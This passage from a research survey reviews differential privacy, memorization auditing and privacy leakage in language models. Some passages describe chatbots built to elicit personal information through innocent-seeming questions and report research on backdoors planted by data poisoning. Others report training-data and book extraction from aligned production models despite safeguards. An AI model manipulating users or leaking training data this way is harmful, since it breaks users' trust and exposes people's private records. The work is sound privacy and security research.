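All these results depend on settings such as the step size, the clipping limit and the batch size. Researchers usually train many times with different settings and keep the best run. Each run uses the private data, but the reported ε typically covers only one run. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that, like most earlier work, they did not count the privacy loss from the other runs.

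Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, showed that the choice of hyperparameters can leak information. In an artificial example, they tuned one setting of a simple classifier on 40 data points, then added eight outliers and tuned it again. The best value changed, so anyone who saw the chosen value could infer whether the outliers were in the data. The paper was one of seven to win an outstanding paper award at ICLR 2022. Liu, Finn and colleagues, in *Announcing the ICLR 2022 Outstanding Paper Award Recipients*, said it addressed "an important blind spot" in earlier privacy analyses.

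If a developer runs an ε-private algorithm a fixed m times and releases the best result, the total privacy loss can be as high as mε. Suppose one person's record makes a poor result e^ε times as likely in a single run. The best of m runs is poor only if all m are poor, so the record makes a poor released result e^(mε) times as likely.

Papernot and Steinke's remedy is to draw the number of runs at random, from a distribution that often gives small numbers. A poor final result then usually means that there were only one or two runs, not that many runs all failed, so it reveals much less about the record. For each run, the program also picks the settings at random from a list. If each run satisfies (ε, 0)-differential privacy and the number of runs follows a truncated negative binomial distribution with shape η > −1, releasing the best run satisfies

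((2 + η)ε, 0)-differential privacy.

With η = 1, the bound is 3ε, which Liu and Talwar had proved in 2019. With η = 0, it falls to 2ε. Neither bound depends on the average number of runs.

DP-SGD needs a δ above zero, so this formula doesn't cover it directly. Papernot and Steinke proved a corresponding bound in Rényi differential privacy, which contains a term that grows with the logarithm of the average number of runs. A practical drawback is that for η up to 1, the most likely number of runs is one, which means no search takes place. In their MNIST experiment, a Poisson distribution gave the best balance of accuracy and privacy. They suggest that developers report ε both with and without the search if counting the search makes ε unacceptably large.

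### A language model trained privately from scratch

Training the whole model with differential privacy avoids the dispute over public pretraining data. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) at Google trained a language model with 1 billion parameters this way. When released, it was the largest open-weight model trained entirely with differential privacy. They used the 13-trillion-token text collection behind Google's earlier Gemma 2 models (a token is a word or part of one) and ran DP-SGD for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 text sequences per step. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

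Quality fell well short of an ordinary model of the same size:

| Benchmark (score in %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues describe the result as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. That comparison is fair for ARC-Easy but generous for HellaSwag. The largest gap to Gemma 3 in this table is on TriviaQA. This is plausible because DP-SGD treats a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a private detail.

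To test for memorization, they took about a million samples of the training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no matches, even allowing for small differences. Every earlier, non-private Gemma model they tested had memorized a detectable amount.

But the guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or one document. A long document fills several sequences, and the training mix could repeat a document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. By the group rule, and ignoring δ, seven copies raise the limit from ε = 2 to ε = 14, and text that recurs across the web has even less protection.

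In 2026, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, tested this weakness with 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text, and always continue the same way there. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary model of similar size. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. In one case, given the first half of a long string of random-looking characters, it produced the second half, which it could hardly have guessed.

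Both findings can be true, because most of the million samples in Google's test probably occurred only once. Diwan and colleagues accept that their result doesn't violate the per-sequence guarantee, but it does show that "no detectable memorization" holds only for the kind of text tested. How much DP-SGD reduced memorization of repeated text is less certain, since Gemma 2 2B is twice VaultGemma's size and Llama was trained on different data.

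A second experiment is much weaker evidence. The researchers asked for contact details under common first names, and two of 200 answers matched real people. They couldn't check whether those details were in the training data.

### Synthetic data from the teachers' vote

PATE-GAN, published at ICLR 2019, keeps PATE's teacher voting but changes what the teachers vote on. It produces synthetic data, artificial records that an organisation can share in place of real ones. Like PATE's MNIST student, it uses a generative adversarial network, which pairs a generator that creates fake records with a discriminator that learns to spot them.

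PATE-GAN splits the private data among several teacher discriminators. They vote on whether each generated record is real, and a student discriminator learns from the noisy result. The generator then learns to produce records that the student classifies as real. Neither the student nor the generator trains on real records. The generated records replace PATE's public inputs, one of its most awkward requirements, but the teachers have to vote again in every round of training, which adds to the privacy loss.

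In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) examined six public implementations of PATE-GAN, three of them from members of the original team. They trained 12 kinds of classifier on the synthetic data and compared the scores with the published ones at ε = 1. The average score's advantage over guessing was 25% to 77% smaller than published, depending on the implementation. On a credit card dataset, the published score was 0.87 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Three implementations scored exactly 0.5, and the best reached 0.74.

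The privacy faults were more serious. Attacks on the synthetic data showed that all six implementations leaked more than their stated ε allowed, and the researchers traced this to 19 violations in the code. The program released alongside the original paper had no teachers. It trained one discriminator on all the data and didn't track the privacy loss. It scored 0.83 on one dataset, above the published 0.64, but this is little evidence for the method because the program didn't implement it. Other implementations divided the data wrongly between teachers or miscalculated ε. Even the one with the fewest faults, in the widely used SmartNoise library, had an error in its privacy accounting.

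These faults are in the programs and don't refute the proof behind PATE-GAN. But users rely on the programs, and two of the libraries that Ganev and colleagues tested each had more than 4,500 downloads a month.

### Votes over prompts, and a different guarantee

In-context learning lets a large language model pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. If the examples come from private records, the model's answers may reveal them. Wu and colleagues addressed this at ICLR 2024 by dividing the examples into separate groups and putting each group in its own prompt. The same model answers the question once per prompt, and a noisy vote selects the final answer.

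The groups of private examples replace PATE's teachers, and as in PATE, one example can change only one vote. The method requires no training, so it works even with a model that users can reach only through a company's service. However, each question requires many calls to the model, and without a student, the system must eventually stop answering.

Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, tried to make the privacy loss from each answer so small that this limit hardly matters. Differential privacy sets the noise by an answer's sensitivity, which nobody can usefully calculate for a neural network. PAC ("probably approximately correct") privacy instead measures how much the answers vary when the training set varies, and adds noise in proportion. If models trained on different random subsets of the records nearly always agree, very little noise is enough.

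The guarantee limits mutual information, a measure of how much the answers reveal about which subset the developer really used. Suppose each record had a 50% chance of being in that subset. If the total information is at most B, an attacker's probability p of guessing a record's membership correctly must satisfy

p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)) ≤ B

A total of B = 0.25 allows an attacker a success rate of up to 84%. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues used 2⁻³² per answer and still had 87.79% accuracy. At that rate, a million answers add up to about 0.00023, which limits the attacker's success rate to 51.08%.

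Simple addition of this kind isn't safe by default, because an attacker can choose each new question in light of the previous answers. The researchers' main theoretical result deals with this. The system tracks what the answers so far would let an attacker infer about the subset, and adjusts the noise for the next answer accordingly. They also trained a student, as in PATE, on 210,000 privately labelled ImageNet pictures. The student reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the attacker's success rate limited to 50.49%.

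Zhu and colleagues compare these limits to differential privacy with ε = 0.04 and ε = 0.02, far below any ε reported for PATE, but only on the success rate of membership inference. Differential privacy holds for every dataset, including one with an extreme outlier, whereas the PAC guarantee is an average over random subsets of one particular pool of records. The student also depends on public images that closely resemble the private ones, so Tramèr and colleagues' criticism of the benchmarks applies here too.

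## Measured leakage, and privacy's place in trustworthy machine learning

ε is a proven limit on leakage, and most language models in use have no such limit. Researchers have to attack a model to find out how much it actually reveals.

### How much language models memorize

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (ICLR 2023), Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models had been trained on the Pile, so the researchers could look up the exact training text. They gave each model the start of a passage and counted the passage as extractable if the model's continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly.

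Each tenfold increase in model size raised the extractable share by about 19 percentage points. Passages were also easier to extract when they occurred more often in the Pile or when the prompt was longer. The largest model completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450, so an auditor who uses short prompts will miss much of what a model has memorized.

Those percentages are high partly because the sample deliberately included many repeated passages. In a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the largest model completed about 7%. A model can also easily predict some text it never trained on, such as number sequences and stock phrases. GPT-2 XL, which had not trained on the Pile, completed 2%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from the largest model but not from GPT-2 XL.

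The pattern was less consistent in other model families. Removing duplicates from the web text used for training lowered the extraction rate from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages repeated fewer than 35 times. It didn't help with the most heavily repeated passages, perhaps because the software had missed near-copies. Meta's OPT models memorized far less of the Pile. Even the 66-billion-parameter version reproduced a smaller share than the smallest GPT-Neo. But OPT's training data only partly overlapped with the Pile, so the researchers couldn't tell whether careful data cleaning or the different mix of text was responsible.

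These are old, small models by current standards. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) studied 20 models in six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Memorization still rose with size, but the rates differed by up to a factor of 100 between families, so size alone is a poor guide to how much a particular model will leak. StarCoder, trained only on code, reproduced nearly 10% of the sampled passages. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same size, which the researchers attribute to its larger training set.

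Ordinary prose also made up a larger share of what larger models memorized. In the Pythia family, it rose from 5.5% of memorized passages at 1 billion parameters to 8.6% at 12 billion. Most of the rest was code and other structured text. The increase matters for privacy because people write emails and messages in prose.

Carlini and colleagues found that their models rarely memorized text that occurred only once. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) shows that large models can memorize a sequence after a single exposure, and that training on random sequences reduces the number of exposures needed to memorize new ones. Like the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues, this result shows what models are able to memorize, and they may memorize much less in ordinary training. Stopping training early may not help much, because *Don't Forget! Decomposing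 the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the mechanisms behind memorization seem to form early, alongside the model's general language ability.

### Auditing a private model with canaries

If a developer has trained a model with differential privacy, an audit can check the claimed ε. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, published at ICLR 2025, used a procedure that needs only one training run:

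1. Create 1,000 canaries, each a string of random tokens followed by a secret token.
2. Pick half of them at random and add those to the training data.
3. Train the model with DP-SGD.
4. Measure how well the finished model predicts each canary's secret, and use the results to make 100 guesses about which canaries were in the training data.
5. Convert the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε.

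The last step uses the limit on an attacker's certainty to work backward from the attack's accuracy to a lower bound on ε. Each canary had a 50% chance of inclusion, so at a given ε an attacker can be right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. If 80 of the 100 guesses are correct, an auditor can be 95% confident that the attack's underlying success rate is above about 72%. Ignoring δ, a rate that high requires an ε of at least about 0.95.

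An audit's result depends heavily on its canaries. Earlier audits used random secrets, which models don't memorize especially well. Panda and colleagues instead added new tokens to the model's vocabulary and used them only as secrets, so nothing else in the training data affected how the model predicted them. In a test on Qwen2.5-0.5B without differential privacy, this raised the share of canaries detected from 4.2% to 49.6%, at a 1% false-positive rate.

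They then audited the smallest GPT-2 model, fine-tuned with a theoretical ε of 4. The new-token canaries gave lower bounds between 0.74 and 1.24 at 95% confidence, depending on the dataset and the fine-tuning method. Random canaries gave 0.13 at most. At 99% confidence, the new-token bounds were between 0.54 and 1.01. (The paper's text reports 1.01 for one run where its table has 0.66.)

The true leakage of that model lies between the audit's bound and 4. A stronger attack might narrow the gap, but this setup could not have closed it, because even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would have given a bound of only 2.99 at 99% confidence. The main experiments also exposed the model to each canary about 100 times. When the model trained on each canary only about once, the lower bound was zero, so the audit detected no leakage but did not rule it out.

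An audit is much more conclusive when its lower bound on ε exceeds the claimed value, because that means the code or the proof is wrong. Ganev and colleagues found this with the PATE-GAN implementations.

### Equal guarantees, unequal leakage

Two models with the same ε can leak very different amounts. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models repeatedly at the same ε, changing only the batch size, number of steps and step size. One dataset consisted of profiles of invented authors, and the secret was the genre each author wrote in. At ε = 8, some versions of Llama 2 7B revealed the genre more than 80% of the time, while others revealed little about it. All the versions performed well on the task. Settings that improved performance often increased memorization, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy at a fixed ε may choose a leakier model.

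The choice of private data matters too. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, an ICLR 2026 oral presentation, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia 1B, which was pretrained on the Pile. Some of the fine-tuning data came from the Pile's own sources of books, code and emails. The rest, English chat dialogues and German Wikipedia articles, was less similar to the Pile. They then ran a strong membership inference attack, using a shadow model fine-tuned on data of the same kind.

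They scored the attack by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5. At ε = 8, the averages were:

| Fine-tuning method | Data unlike the pretraining data | Data like the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning (trains extra inputs to the model) | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| LoRA (trains small matrices added to each layer) | 0.64 | 0.71 |
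| All parameters | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Last layer only | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.78 |

On average, leakage was higher when the private data resembled the pretraining data. Direct overlap made almost no difference, since book text from the pretraining set scored 0.76 and held-back text from the same source scored 0.77. The average depends heavily on the prefix-tuning results, and training only the last layer gave the opposite pattern, so the finding doesn't hold for every method. Three other Pythia models showed the same overall direction, so it probably isn't due to chance.

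This is consistent with differential privacy, because ε = 8 permits an AUC of up to 0.9997 and both averages are far below that. DP-SGD's guarantee holds whatever parameters training starts from, so pretraining can change how much leakage occurs but can't push it above the limit.

Marek and colleagues recommend an ε below about 0.1 for sensitive data, but their results at ε = 0.1 are hard to interpret. That guarantee should limit an attacker to 52.5% certainty. Even on a generous reading, where the attacker compares two records in the same model, the AUC should stay below about 0.55. The strong attack averaged 0.61 on dissimilar data and 0.64 on similar data, so these two figures can't be taken as leakage that the guarantee allows. One possible reason for the high scores is that the researchers tuned the attack and reported its best score. Another is that they counted each 256-token chunk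 as a record, which weakens the protection of longer documents, as with VaultGemma.

The strong attack also assumes a well-equipped attacker. When the attacker had only the public pretrained model for comparison, the average AUC at ε = 8 fell to 0.51 on dissimilar data and 0.55 on similar data.

Private fine-tuning did little to protect the pretraining data. The test used 505 Pile passages that a larger Pythia model had memorized. After fine-tuning with most methods, Pythia 1B could often still reproduce more than 460 of them. Prefix tuning at ε = 0.1 reduced the number to about 430.

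### Personal facts that no one memorized

All of these tests look for information about the training data. A model can also infer personal facts from text that someone gives it later. For example, if a person mentions which school exam they are revising for and which tram they take, a model may be able to work out their age and city.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023; published at ICLR 2024) found that language models could infer personal information from text at a scale that had not been practical before. Neither removing identifying details from the text nor the models' alignment training reliably prevented this. The paper also warned of chatbots that ask harmless-looking questions to collect personal information. Models have become much more capable since then, so the risk has probably grown.

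Training with a smaller ε doesn't help here, because the person's text was never in the training data. The model needs only general knowledge, such as which cities have trams and at what age people sit a certain exam. The smoking study harmed Rick in the same way.

### Is stability the common problem?

ICLR's *Towards Trustworthy ML* (2020) was a one-day workshop on security and privacy, planned for Addis Ababa but held online. Nicolas Papernot, first author of both PATE papers, chaired it, and Florian Tramèr was co-chair. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also funded AI safety research, sponsored the event and paid for a best paper award.

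The organisers argued that researchers in separate fields were studying versions of one problem. They suggested that memorization, adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) and bias could all be seen as "questions around the (in-)stability of ML models". They also criticised much existing work for choosing problems that were mathematically convenient but hard to relate to real threats. ICLR still groups these subjects together, listing "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy" as a single topic in its 2027 call for papers, though this is stronger evidence of how the conference sorts submissions than of whether the problems have a common solution.

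The idea works well for privacy and data poisoning, an attack that plants records in the training data to change a model's behaviour, because both depend on how much influence a few training records have. By the group rule, and ignoring δ, an attacker who plants ten records at ε = 0.1 can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.7. With a hundred records the limit is about 22,000, so the protection covers only small attacks. One paper at the workshop proposed PATE-like student–teacher ensembles as a defence against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker can plant by poisoning the training data.

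Adversarial examples involve a different kind of stability, because they change the input, not the training data or the model. A PATE student with a small ε could still misclassify a "7" after someone altered a few pixels.

Bias fits the idea least well, because a model can be stable and still treat a group badly. Stability may even make bias worse. If a group has only a few records in the training data, the model can learn about that group only if those records noticeably influence it, and private training limits that influence.

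### Who loses accuracy

Experiments support this concern. In *DP-SGD vs PATE*, Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021) cite earlier findings that DP-SGD reduces accuracy most for under-represented groups, and that the gap widens as the privacy guarantee gets stricter. They tested whether PATE has the same problem, using a version of MNIST with 500 training images of the digit 8 and 5,000 of every other digit.

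Both methods did worse on the 8s than on other digits, but PATE's accuracy on them was roughly twice that of DP-SGD at the same ε. Uniyal and colleagues suggest that the noise DP-SGD adds at every step obscures the weak signal from a rare class, whereas PATE's teachers train without noise. PATE also had the advantage of public images, as in the 2017 results.

On SVHN, the digit 8 had half as many images as each of the other digits. Both methods scored below 5% on it, worse than the 10% expected from random guessing. PATE was more consistent between runs, but that matters little at such low accuracy.

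PATE's advantage also depends on the number of teachers. Ten teachers gave the best results for the rare class. With 250 teachers on MNIST, accuracy on the 8s was close to zero because each teacher had only about two of them. But using fewer teachers weakens the privacy guarantee. The 2018 voting rule may also disadvantage people who are rare in the data, because teachers tend to disagree about them and the rule withholds labels when teachers disagree.

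A later paper with the same main title, *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021), compared the two approaches for generating synthetic images. Both affected small classes unevenly, though the effect was much smaller for PATE-GAN. However, as privacy increased, PATE-GAN made class sizes more unequal, while the DP-SGD generator made them more equal. Ganev and colleagues later found privacy faults in all six PATE-GAN implementations they examined, so the comparison would be worth repeating with corrected code.

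The people with the most unusual records, who are most at risk from memorization, would therefore also lose the most accuracy if the developer prevents it. Collecting more data about them would help accuracy, but would mean asking more of them to hand over sensitive records.

### What alignment training leaves in place

Alignment training teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It also appeared to stop chatbots from reciting their training data in ordinary use, as developers had hoped, but the memorized text was still in the models' parameters. Nasr, Rando and colleagues showed this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (ICLR 2025) by recovering thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models.

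*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that extraction remained a risk in tests from August and September 2025, even with safeguards in the models and the systems around them. The safeguards sometimes helped. In one test, GPT-4.1 refused to continue after reproducing about 4% of a book. Popular books are easy to extract because passages from them recur across the web, so these results don't show how easily someone could extract a private email that appeared once in the training data.

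For alignment research, the finding is a warning about how to test a model. A developer who had checked these chatbots only through normal conversations would have concluded that they didn't reveal training data. Panda and colleagues similarly criticize developers who test for memorization with random canaries and report finding very little.
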